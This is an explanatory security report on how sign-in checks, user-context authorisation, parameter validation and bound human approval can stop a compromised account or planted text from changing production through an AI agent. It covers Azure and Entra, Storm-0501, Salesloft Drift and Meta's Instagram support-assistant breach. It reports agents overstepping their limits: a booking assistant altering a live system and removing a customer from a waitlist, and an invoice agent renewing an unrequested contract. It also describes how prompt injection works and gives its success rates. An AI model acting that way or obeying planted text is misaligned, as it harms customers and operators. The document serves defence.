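# Controls that can stop a compromised account from changing production through an AI agent: sign-in checks, user authorisation, parameter validation and human approval

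## How a compromised account can lead to a production change

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any other system the agent can operate, such as a mailbox, a ticket queue, a database or the program that installs new releases on a company's servers. To operate a tool, the agent sends a tool call, which *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes as the name of an operation together with a set of parameters. For example, a call to a bank-transfer tool would include an amount and an account number. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step.

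Many tools only read data, but a sensitive tool can change or delete live data, permissions, accounts or running services. Production means the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to test and staging copies. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly advised organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). But Microsoft warned the same year that organisations are deploying multi-system agents faster than they are adapting the identity and authorisation rules meant to constrain them.

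### From an account to a live database

At a hypothetical online retailer, staff type requests to a deployment agent, which changes settings on the company's servers and databases. A thief takes over a support engineer's account and asks the agent to cut how long the payments database keeps its records from 365 days to one.

The compromised account makes the thief look like an employee. The agent turns the thief's one-sentence request into a call to a tool, here the database's administration service. The service executes the call, and the live system deletes nearly a year of payment records. The thief does not need to know how databases work, because the agent supplies that knowledge.

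An access token is a digital pass that a sign-in service issues after a successful sign-in and that other systems accept instead of asking the user to sign in again. The agent needs a token too, and the company must decide whose. With on-behalf-of access, the agent uses a token issued for the signed-in user and can do only what that user may do. The alternative is an agent identity, a separate account for the agent with its own rights. According to Microsoft, teams consistently fail to decide which of the two their agent uses, or whether it combines them.

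A control at one of these links is a breakpoint if, when it works, the chain goes no further. Four breakpoints matter here:

- Who signed in? Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Conditional access adds rules that allow, block or further check a request according to who asks, from where, on what device and at what risk.
- May this person do this to this object? User-context authorisation is a check, at the tool, that the real user behind the request has the right to this action on this particular thing.
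- Are these values allowed? Parameter validation is a check by ordinary code, outside the model, on the values in the tool call.
- Does another person want this exact change? Human approval is a decision by a person before execution. A bound approval is valid only for one exact change and for a limited time, and the system checks it again when it makes the change.

According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent sign in to a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

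### Thieves, planted text and honest mistakes

Someone who steals only a password still has to pass MFA, but someone who copies a live access token may not, because the token already represents a successful sign-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tokens are easy to steal when organisations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Stopping the agent may not end the attacker's access because, as OpenAI points out, a token already issued to another service can remain valid after the task ends.

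The chain can also start without any theft. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a customer's complaint, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because the model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and every retrieved document as one undifferentiated sequence. At the invented company, the planted instructions could be in a complaint that the genuine support engineer asks the agent to summarise. MFA would not stop this, because the right person signed in and her request was harmless.

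How often models follow planted instructions varies widely. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, found that 19.6 per cent of runs succeeded on average. Newer or more capable models did not consistently do better, with a rate of 26.3 per cent for GPT-5 and 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Some models now resist much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but when the model worked through a graphical screen, the breach rate reached 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

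Even 2 per cent is a lot for a tool that can delete payment records. So it matters what the agent can do once the model has followed the wrong instruction. Muruaga bases his case on this, arguing that an agent without access to an outbound mail tool cannot mail documents out, whatever text it receives.

Finally, the agent may make a mistake even when nobody has attacked it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that was asked to book gym classes in Australia. The assistant altered the live booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal would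 commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

| Control | Stolen account | Planted instructions | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA and conditional access | Can stop it, unless the thief holds a live session | No bearing | No bearing |
| User-context authorisation | Stops it where the account lacks the right | Caps the harm at the user's rights | Caps the harm at the user's rights |
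| Parameter validation | Stops forbidden values, but may accept the thief's request as the user's | Can stop values that came from untrusted text | Can stop values outside the task |
| Human approval | Can stop it if someone else decides | Can stop it | Can stop it |

### The stolen support account, step by step

Suppose first that the thief has only the support engineer's password. The sign-in service refuses the login because there is no second proof and the company has never registered the laptop, so the thief's message never reaches the agent. A thief with a copied token does not need to sign in, so MFA is not checked unless the company requires fresh proof before a change to production.

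The request then goes through the agent to the database's administration service. If the agent acts on behalf of the user, the service receives the support engineer's identity, the operation and the name of the live payments database. Support staff have no rights over payments, so the service rejects the request. If the agent acts under its own identity, the service receives the request as coming from the deployment agent and carries it out, because that agent is allowed to change any database.

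Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy, in which a user with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that. The agencies also warn that checking rights only once, at start-up, leaves an outdated authorisation that an attacker can exploit. Microsoft recommends that every downstream tool check role and scope again on each call.

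If the support engineer were instead on call, and the company had given her temporary permission to change settings on live databases, the thief would pass the user-context authorisation check. The check would be working as designed, because the account does have that permission.

Parameter validation comes next. A format check accepts both the database name and the figure of one day in the call, since the database exists and one is a whole number. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) explains in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that a type check can reject a malformed payout account number but cannot tell whether a well-formed one belongs to the merchant or to an attacker. Catching a well-formed but wrong value requires a list or limit that people wrote in advance and the model cannot alter. Mellafe Zuvic audited three widely used agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent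 Toolkit, and found that none of them checks the values in each call against such a policy by default.

Even code of this kind needs testing. Mellafe Zuvic's gate blocked all 48 hostile variations in its test suite, but an earlier prototype allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it.

At the invented company, a rule that payment records must stay for at least 90 days would reject the thief's figure. A thief who asked for 90 days would pass that rule and still destroy nine months of records. Tying values to their source helps more against planted text than against theft. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) proposes two tests for each important value: whether the evidence supports it, and whether the source of that evidence is allowed to set it. *ToolFence* (2026) shows why both are necessary with an example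 in which a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named on a bill, and a planted instruction proposes the same payment to another account. The tool and the amount are correct, so only the origin of the account number reveals the attack. A thief inside the user's account would pass the source test, because software can't distinguish the thief's message from the user's own request. The rule has to depend on something the account does not control, such as a fixed minimum or a change plan written by the payments team.

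If the thief asks for 90 days, the change now waits for a member of the payments team, who sees a request from the support engineer's account to cut retention on the live payments database from 365 days to 90. The team has no such plan, so the team member refuses and, ideally, phones the support engineer.

That outcome depends on how the approval is arranged. Muruaga notes that instructing the agent to always ask before deleting is not an approval gate, because the model can ignore the instruction; the block has to sit in software outside the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The approver also needs to pay attention, and *ToolFence* casts doubt on whether approvers do, since users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The request has to reach someone other than the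 support engineer, because the thief can approve it if it appears in the engineer's own chat window.

### The arithmetic of layers

Security people call the use of several controls in a row defence in depth, and there is a simple sum behind it. The figures here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose attacks pass the sign-in controls at a rate of 0.1, user-context authorisation at 0.2, parameter validation at 0.3 and human approval at 0.2. If the controls fail independently, so that getting past one does not change the odds at the next, the rates multiply:

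0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012

That is 12 attacks in 10,000. If the thief has a live session on the on-call engineer's account, the first two controls let every attack through, so 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of attacks succeed, or 600 in 10,000. If the approval request also goes to the stolen account, only parameter validation can stop the attack, and 0.3 of attacks get through, or 3,000 in 10,000. That is 250 times the first figure, even though the company still runs all four controls.

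The share of attacks that gets through is the first control's pass rate, times the second's among attacks that passed the first, times the third's among attacks that passed both, and so on. The company can use the rates it measured for each control separately only if the controls are independent. A small share of attacks with a much higher pass rate can raise the average sharply. If one attack in ten starts from a live session and the other nine face the four independent rates, the total is 0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 0.007. That is nearly six times the original 0.0012, and the live sessions account for 85 per cent of it.

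*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safety techniques, each failing one time in ten, would all fail together once in ten billion if their failures were independent. Chemical engineers require this independence in their layer of protection analysis. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines a layer as independent only if it can prevent the accident regardless of the initiating event and of what any other layer does. A layer that fails this test gets no credit for reducing risk, according to Jin in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*. An approval request sent to the stolen account fails the test, because the theft that started the chain also lets the attacker approve the request.

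*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which deserved blocking. Of those 560, the rules missed 13.4 per cent and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. When two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent were paired, 5.2 per cent got past both, compared with an expected 1.1 per cent. No attacker was adapting to the defences in these tests, so the result for the rules and judge together may not hold against someone who targets the actions both miss.

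A control also has to be able to detect the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this with made-up detection rates. In its model, a filter on the user's input cuts the success rate of instructions planted in documents only from 80 to 76 per cent, because the filter never reads the documents. MFA doesn't read them either, so its pass rate for planted instructions is 1, meaning it stops none of them.

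Whether the controls are independent therefore matters as much as how many there are. When the thief is in a live session and the approval request goes to the stolen account, 0.3 of attacks would still get through even if the invented company added a fifth control that also trusts that account. Sending the existing approval request to a colleague instead would bring the figure back to 0.06.

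## Azure: multi-factor sign-in for resource changes and access rules for agents

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. Organisations use it to rent servers, databases and networks, which Microsoft calls resources. Since 1 October 2025, Microsoft has been phasing in a rule that anyone who creates, updates or deletes a resource must have passed multi-factor authentication (MFA), whichever program sends the request. Sign-in checks are probably the easiest of the four controls for a supplier to impose on all its customers at once, so the Azure rule is a useful example of how far such a control reaches when an agent sends the request.

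### A check at the moment of the change

Microsoft split the multi-factor sign-in requirement into two phases. Phase 1 began in October 2024 and covers the websites where administrators manage things by hand, such as the Azure portal. Engineers also make many changes by typing commands in a terminal, applying configuration files, or running scripts that send requests straight to Azure's programming interface, and an agent works in much the same way. Phase 2 covers all of these routes.

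Practical 365's *Microsoft doubles down on Azure MFA enforcement* explains that before Phase 2, a user could pass MFA once in the portal and then use the command-line tools without another challenge. The new check runs on Microsoft's server in Azure Resource Manager, the service that receives requests to change resources, so nobody can avoid it by switching clients or writing their own.

A user who signs in with only a password can still list her company's databases from the command line, because Phase 2 exempts read operations. If she tries to delete one, the server refuses and returns an error with a claims challenge, a machine-readable demand for proof that she has passed MFA. Some clients then open the MFA prompt, while others only show the error, so Microsoft recommends recent versions of its command-line tools.

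An agent working for that user can't answer the multi-factor prompt, so its software has to pass it back to her. If the developers didn't build that step, the deletion fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

The rule has no exceptions for particular people. It covers guests, students, test environments and the emergency accounts that companies keep in case normal sign-in fails. Users whom an administrator had excluded from the company's own MFA policy now need MFA for these operations too.

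The multi-factor sign-in requirement applies only to requests to Azure Resource Manager, so it does not cover a command that goes directly to a database and deletes its rows. It also generally does not cover requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs manage users, groups and permissions. Microsoft also excludes its separate clouds for the US government and other sovereign customers.

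### The accounts that the rule leaves out

The largest exemption from the two phases is for workload identities, which are accounts for software. These include service principals, which represent applications, and managed identities, which are service principals whose credentials Azure manages. Microsoft exempts both because no person is available to approve a sign-in prompt.

Some companies run automated jobs under ordinary user accounts, which must now pass MFA. Microsoft advises moving these jobs to workload identities. This is sound advice, since an account with a password and no owner is risky to keep. But workload identities don't have to pass MFA, so protection then depends on how well the company guards the software's credentials and how tightly it limits the software's permissions.

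An agent's own identity is exempt from the MFA requirement because Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* classes it as a subtype of service principal. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) reports that its tester could give agent identities Azure roles as strong as Owner and met no restriction on such roles. An Owner can change or delete everything in the part of Azure that the role covers. If the hypothetical retailer ran its payments database on Azure and gave the deployment agent that role over it, the agent could make the thief's change without anyone passing MFA at the server.

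The retailer could still require MFA when staff sign in to the agent's application. Microsoft's rule does not cover applications that customers host on Azure, so their owners set the sign-in requirements.

### How far the rollout has got

Microsoft says Phase 1 reached every Azure customer's portal sign-ins in March 2025, but it has given no coverage figure for Phase 2. Its notice to administrators, *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025*, allowed customers to postpone Phase 2 until July 2026. As of 5 December 2026, the Phase 2 announcement still described enforcement only as gradual from the start date. Practical 365 complained at the outset that Microsoft had not explained what "gradually" meant.

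The rule may not be active for a given company even after the postponement period ends, because a customer's most senior administrator can ask Microsoft to lift enforcement temporarily after it starts. Administrators can check the status of their own tenant, the company's separate directory of accounts and settings in Microsoft's cloud. A company can also use conditional access to require MFA for all its users and resources without waiting for Microsoft.

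### Three ways for an agent to get a token

Microsoft Entra ID signs people and software in to Azure, Microsoft 365 and many other systems. When an agent needs a file, mailbox or database that Entra protects, it must first get an access token. Each token has one subject, the identity to which Entra issued it, and one audience, the system that will accept it. Microsoft applies conditional access policies to that pair. The agent's displayed name doesn't affect which policies apply, and the identity of the person typing matters only if that person is the token's subject.

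Entra evaluates the policies only when it issues or refreshes a token, although some systems also support a mechanism that responds to certain events in near real time.

**On behalf of a user.** This is the most common arrangement. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes the sequence, which would run as follows at the retailer:

1. The support engineer signs in to the agent's application. Entra applies the company's policies to her and issues a token whose audience is that application.
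2. She types her request, and the model chooses a tool call to the database's administration service.
3. The application cannot forward her first token, because its audience is the application and not the database service. It sends the token to Entra and requests a new one for the database service.
4. Entra applies the policies again, now for the engineer and the database service together. If she meets them, it issues the second token.
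5. The agent presents the second token. The service validates it and uses its contents to decide what to allow.

If the agent then needs a second system, it must make another exchange to get another token. The agent also cannot start the process alone. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, it must receive the user's token from a client application, and users must consent to the access.

The second token lists the engineer as its subject and carries the agent's identifier in a separate field. Microsoft notes that this lets audit logs attribute the request to the right client. Investigators can then tell whether the engineer made a deletion herself or the agent made it for her.

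Because the subject is a person, the policy can require MFA, a company-managed device or a sign-in without signs of risk, as it could for anyone else. It uses the location where she signs in, not where the agent runs. The retailer could set a stricter policy for the payments database than for the chat window. A thief with a stolen session might then be able to talk to the agent but fail at step 4, because his laptop is not a managed device.

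Microsoft tells administrators to assign the policy to users and groups, but it is easy to assign it to agent identities by mistake. A policy assigned that way has no effect on this traffic, because the agent is not the subject. An unofficial log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, had recorded this clarification by 3 November 2026.

An agent acts as itself when it works with no user present, for example to produce a report every night, or when it serves users who have no access to the system it calls. It requests a token under its own agent identity. That identity has no password and relies on credentials held by its blueprint, a template from which a company creates one or more agents.

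Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists blocking as the only available control for such an agent. The agent can't complete MFA, and no person is there to do it. The only condition is agent risk, which replaces the user's device and location and estimates how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent. Microsoft raises the risk level when, for example, an agent contacts resources outside its usual pattern, signs in unusually often or keeps failing to get access.

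Microsoft therefore recommends that the administrator block all agent identities except those the company has reviewed. This was still its guidance for these agents as of 23 November 2026. Microsoft also says that a company needs a separate Agent 365 licence or a bundle that includes it. Basing the block on risk requires a higher tier of Entra as well.

This policy would barely hinder the thief at the retailer. The deployment agent is on the approved list, and it changes databases so often that one more change may not raise its risk level. The agent is again a confused deputy, and Entra never checks the stolen account. The policy can stop a rogue or unreviewed agent, but not an approved one acting for the wrong person.

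Okta, an identity company that competes with Microsoft and sells products for this purpose, tested the difference in *An AI agent is not a service app*, using an assistant that answered employees' questions about pay. When the testers set it up as an ordinary service application, it could obtain permission to read every salary in the company and change anyone's pay, neither of which the employee could do. When they gave it an agent identity in Okta's system, with the same user and policy, the system denied the identical request. This was a vendor's demonstration on one server, so it shows only that the failure can happen and that the choice of identity alone can decide the outcome.

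An agent can act through **its own user account** if it needs something only users have, such as a mailbox or a place in a team chat. An administrator creates the account and links it to the agent's identity, one account to one agent. Microsoft calls this sort of agent a digital worker. The token's subject is then the agent's user account, not a human user or the agent identity.

This third arrangement is the easiest to get wrong. Microsoft says a policy for "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts, despite its name. A policy for agent identities leaves them out too. Administrators have to select these accounts as a separate category, which Microsoft still labelled a preview in mid-2026.

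An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation listed blocking as the policy's only option, but by June 2026 administrators could also require the agent to run on a company-managed device or connect through an approved network. These controls suit agents that operate a desktop, usually on a cloud PC that the company manages. An agent that runs directly in cloud infrastructure has no device to check, so a device rule without the right condition would lock it out permanently. The policy still cannot require MFA because, according to Microsoft Tech Community, AI agents cannot perform it.

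An agent's user account can inherit a group's access without being subject to the group's MFA requirement. Many companies use dynamic groups, which add every account that matches a rule and give it the group's access. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test in which a plain rule for all member users also added an agent's user account. But according to the change log, a conditional access policy that an administrator assigns to a group of users does not apply to an agent's account in that group. The test also identified a condition that keeps agents out of such groups, but somebody has to add it.

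It is unclear what happens when an agent uses an account that can never pass MFA to change an Azure resource. Microsoft's description of the mandatory MFA rule covers all user accounts and does not mention agents. Taken literally, the rule would block every change from such an account. A company that plans to give an agent this kind of access should test it first.

| How the agent gets its token | Subject of the token | Where the policy must point | What the policy can require |
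|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The signed-in user | Users and groups | MFA, a managed device, a permitted location or low risk; or it can block |
| As itself | The agent identity | Agent identities or their blueprint | Nothing; it can only block, for example when agent risk is high |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | Agents' user accounts | A managed device or approved network, for agents on managed computers; or it can block |

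All of this depends on Entra issuing the token. If an agent uses an API key, a fixed secret sent with each request, Entra is not involved, and Microsoft confirms that conditional access does not apply. A key in a configuration file is often the quickest way to connect an agent to a tool, but it bypasses every policy in the table. The policies also don't apply in tenants that use security defaults, the basic protection that Microsoft suggests to customers without conditional access.

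Even a correct policy only controls whether Entra issues a token, so the tool itself has to check whether that user may change that database.

### Where the 99.2 per cent comes from

Microsoft justifies the Azure rule with the claim that MFA can block more than 99.2 per cent of attacks that compromise accounts. Oddly, the words "Microsoft research" in Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* link to a 2019 post with a different figure, 99.9 per cent. The number matches a later paper by a team at the company, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*

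The researchers could not count break-ins directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. They started with business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists had examined these accounts' logs and confirmed that 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it were compromised. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of all compromised accounts these cases made up, and scaled up the counts. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate drug use, which people also under-report.

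For accounts with MFA the share was between 2.20 and 3.01 per cent, and for those without it was between 0.18 and 0.26 per cent. Dividing the confirmed cases by these shares gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079 and 1.0071 per cent of each group. The reduction in risk is

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 0.9922

or 99.22 per cent. Sampling error hardly matters here. With the least favourable end of both ranges, the result would still be about 98.9 per cent.

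The bigger doubts are about what the comparison shows. The researchers use the formula for vaccine effectiveness, but nobody assigned accounts to MFA at random. Companies that turn it on probably also take more care in other ways, which may explain some of the 99 per cent. The method also starts from activity that looked suspicious, so it may miss an intruder who uses a copied token from a plausible place. All the authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the product under study. The data are now four years old and come from people signing in, before agents were common.

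A second test in the same paper is more relevant to stolen accounts. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of those attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66 per cent of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed just under 1 per cent of the time.

Sign-in checks are less effective when the attacker has chosen the victim. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study of consumer Google accounts, by Doerfler and colleagues, in which sign-in challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks and 96 per cent of bulk phishing, but only 76 per cent of targeted attacks. The Google figures cover a different population and are not directly comparable. The figure for targeted attacks still matters here, because someone who wants to delete a particular retailer's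 payment records is a targeted attacker. The illustrative pass rate of 0.1 used earlier for the sign-in controls lies between Meyer and colleagues' 0.014 for leaked passwords and the Google study's 0.24 for targeted attacks.

Microsoft's more recent *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which introduces its annual report for July 2024 to June 2025, says that phishing-resistant MFA can block over 99 per cent of identity-based attacks. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys, tie the proof of identity to the genuine website, so a user cannot hand it to a fake one. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* says that more than 97 per cent of the identity attacks in Microsoft's report were attempts to guess passwords. These are the easiest attacks for MFA to stop, which helps to explain the high figure.

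An average like that can hide weak results against more skilled attacks. Suppose 97 of 100 attacks are password guessing and MFA stops them all. It then needs to stop only two of the other three to reach 99%, so it could let through a third of the more skilled attacks and still match the headline figure. Help Net Security also mentions gaps in MFA coverage, particularly for service accounts and other non-human identities, and one of those gaps played a part in an attack that Microsoft described the same year.

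### Storm-0501: an administrator account with no second factor

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money from companies. In *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025), Microsoft Threat Intelligence described the group's attack on a large enterprise with many subsidiaries. No AI agent took part, but the attackers did to a live Azure environment what the thief wants to do to the retailer's database.

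The group, already inside the company's own network, first tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users. These attempts failed, probably because of conditional access and MFA, according to Microsoft. The group then found a non-human account that had the highest administrator role in the company's Entra directory and no registered MFA method. The attackers reset its password in the company's network, and the company's normal synchronisation copied the new password to the cloud.

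The company's policies required MFA, but the account had never registered a method. The sign-in process therefore prompted anyone with the password to register one, and the attackers registered their own. From then on they passed every MFA check as that administrator. Another policy required a company-managed device for the Azure portal, which delayed them until they found a suitable machine among those they controlled. They then gave themselves the Owner role over the company's Azure subscriptions, copied data out and deleted resources on a large scale, including backups. Locks and retention rules on the storage blocked some deletions. The group demanded a ransom.

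The mandatory MFA rule would not have stopped them on its own, since they could satisfy it with the method they had just registered. Microsoft recommends a separate conditional access policy to protect registration, which can, for example, allow new methods only from a trusted place or device. Companies can also look for privileged accounts with no MFA method and either register one or remove the privileges. This is especially important for accounts set up for software, which people don't sign in to and forget about.

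### Salesloft Drift: tokens that no longer needed a sign-in

Drift is a chat agent for sales websites that belongs to the software company Salesloft. It connected to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records, to pass on what visitors told it. Each customer had approved the connection once, and Drift held a token for it from then on.

In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft later traced the theft to an intrusion into its own systems, in which the attackers had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

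Even the best MFA for the customers' staff would have made no difference, because no employee was signing in. MFA had applied when an administrator approved the connection, perhaps years earlier. Salesforce then received requests with valid tokens from an application that the customer had approved. An agent at the retailer that kept a long-lived token for the payments database would be exposed in the same way.

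Controls on the token could still have helped. Google advised companies to narrow what connected applications may do and to restrict the network addresses from which they may connect, and either measure limits the use of a stolen token even when it is valid. The access ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens.

By then the attackers had searched the exported records for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Customers and support staff paste such secrets into support tickets, where they stay. Each secret was a possible way into another company's production systems, and Google told those affected to treat the secrets in their data as compromised and replace them.

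## Instagram: a support assistant that did not check who owned the account

In spring 2026, Instagram's account recovery system did not properly check whether the person asking to reset a password owned the account. People asked Meta's AI support assistant for help with accounts that were not theirs, and the system let them set new passwords.

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, began testing the assistant on Facebook in December 2025. By March 2026, the assistant could reset passwords as well as answer questions, according to an update that month to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). Meta offered these actions inside Facebook first and planned to add them to Instagram. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

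### How strangers reset the passwords

On 31 May 2026, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts spread through Telegram channels. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted there. In the video, the attacker requested a password reset for someone else's account, chose to chat with the support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker used to set a new password.

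The attackers also used a connection that appeared to come from near the victim's home. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) inferred that the assistant relied on location to decide whom to help. A familiar location can lower the estimated risk, but it doesn't prove who is connecting, because an attacker can choose where a connection seems to come from.

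Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, also describes a system that accepted an email address supplied by a stranger, but it does not mention linking a new address. According to the letter, a locked-out user could ask for a reset link by email, and the system should have compared the address given with the one on file. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, the system sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the accounts.

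Meta's spokesman Andy Stone blamed failed back-end checks, not the AI agent (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). That is a fair description of the bug, since ordinary code should compare the two email addresses. But Meta had connected the assistant to a recovery system with a broken check, so anyone who could type a request could exploit the bug.

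Some attackers took over the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and a senior Space Force official's account, and posted pro-Iranian messages on them. Others wanted short user names, which collectors buy. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people who lost accounts could not find a way to reach a human about the problem.

### Dates and numbers

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta dated the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May.

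The listing has no end date, so the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May are the time until Meta noticed, and attacks may have continued a little longer. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, puts the start at around 17 April. Misuse may have begun earlier, since Engadget cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

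Meta's letter to Nebraska suggests that 20,225 is the maximum number of accounts attackers compromised, although The Decoder and this week in security both reported it as a minimum. The letter covers 37 Nebraska users whose passwords somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (2FA, which is MFA with exactly two proofs) and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the owners. If it counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is an upper bound too.

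Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, give a larger number of about 34,000 affected accounts. They say attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. They don't explain what happened to the other 14,000. One possibility is that attackers reset the passwords but could not log in.

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported further takeovers after Meta had announced a fix. It also relayed an unconfirmed claim made on Telegram that Meta had only removed the button that opened the chat, while its servers still accepted the same requests from scripts. This conflicts with Meta's statement that it removed the faulty code path. If the claim is true, removing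 the button was not an effective control, because it hid the chat from ordinary users without changing which requests the servers accepted.

### Accounts with a second factor

According to Meta's letter, an attacker with the new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who posted the video also said the method failed on every account with MFA.

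Neither side is neutral. Meta was writing to a regulator, and the hackers were showing off their method. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says that those who shared it were also advertising stolen user names for sale. They had good reason to exaggerate the method's reach, which makes their admission of a limit more credible. Meta's count can't show whether accounts with 2FA were also taken, because it includes only accounts without 2FA.

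In the one contrary report, Jane Manchun Wong, known for finding unreleased features in apps' code, described losing a secondary account to an attacker despite 2FA. Android Authority concluded that the attackers could bypass the second factor, but one takeover does not show how the attacker got in. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but had not compromised them. On balance, 2FA probably prevented takeovers by this method.

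MFA should protect an account against this attack because a password reset replaces the password and leaves the second factor in place. The broken email check did not weaken that protection. If Meta had also let the assistant remove the second factor for users who had lost their phones, the same mistake could have exposed accounts with MFA too. Instagram's MFA was optional, unlike the MFA for Azure changes, so it protected only the people who had turned it on.

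### Matching the user to the account

The missing check was user-context authorisation, which depends on knowing the user, the action and the object. The action and the object can come from the tool call, even though the model wrote the call from a stranger's message, because the tool refuses the call if the user does not own the account it names. But the user's identity has to come from the authenticated session, a record that the server creates at sign-in and that neither the model nor the person typing can edit. If the model filled in the user's name from the chat instead, an attacker could pass the check by typing the victim's name.

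For a signed-in user who wants a new email address on an account, the check works like this:

1. The server identifies the user from the session.
2. The model reads the request and writes a tool call with the account and the new address.
3. The software that runs the agent attaches the user's identity to the call, outside the text that the model wrote. The token exchange in Entra is one way to do this.
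4. The tool looks up who owns the account in the call and compares the owner with the user.
5. If they match, the tool changes that account. If they differ, or if no trusted identity came with the call, it refuses.

Account recovery is harder because someone who is locked out has no session, so the system has to rely on something the owner registered earlier, such as an email address, a phone number or a passkey. The comparison that failed at Meta was a check of this kind. Its purpose was to establish who was asking, although it resembles parameter validation because it tests a value in the request.

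A safer rule is to send the link only to the address on file and accept no address from the conversation. This stops a stranger from redirecting the link and removes an address comparison that the code could get wrong. However, it doesn't help honest users who have also lost access to their old mailbox. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's view that Meta built the assistant partly to help these users relink lost email addresses. They need another way to prove they own the account, and Meta has added an optional selfie video to its recovery process.

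Instagram's recovery system was another confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy named in a 1988 paper on operating systems. A stranger had no right to reset the password of the Obama White House account, but the recovery system could reset any password and reset this one at the stranger's request.

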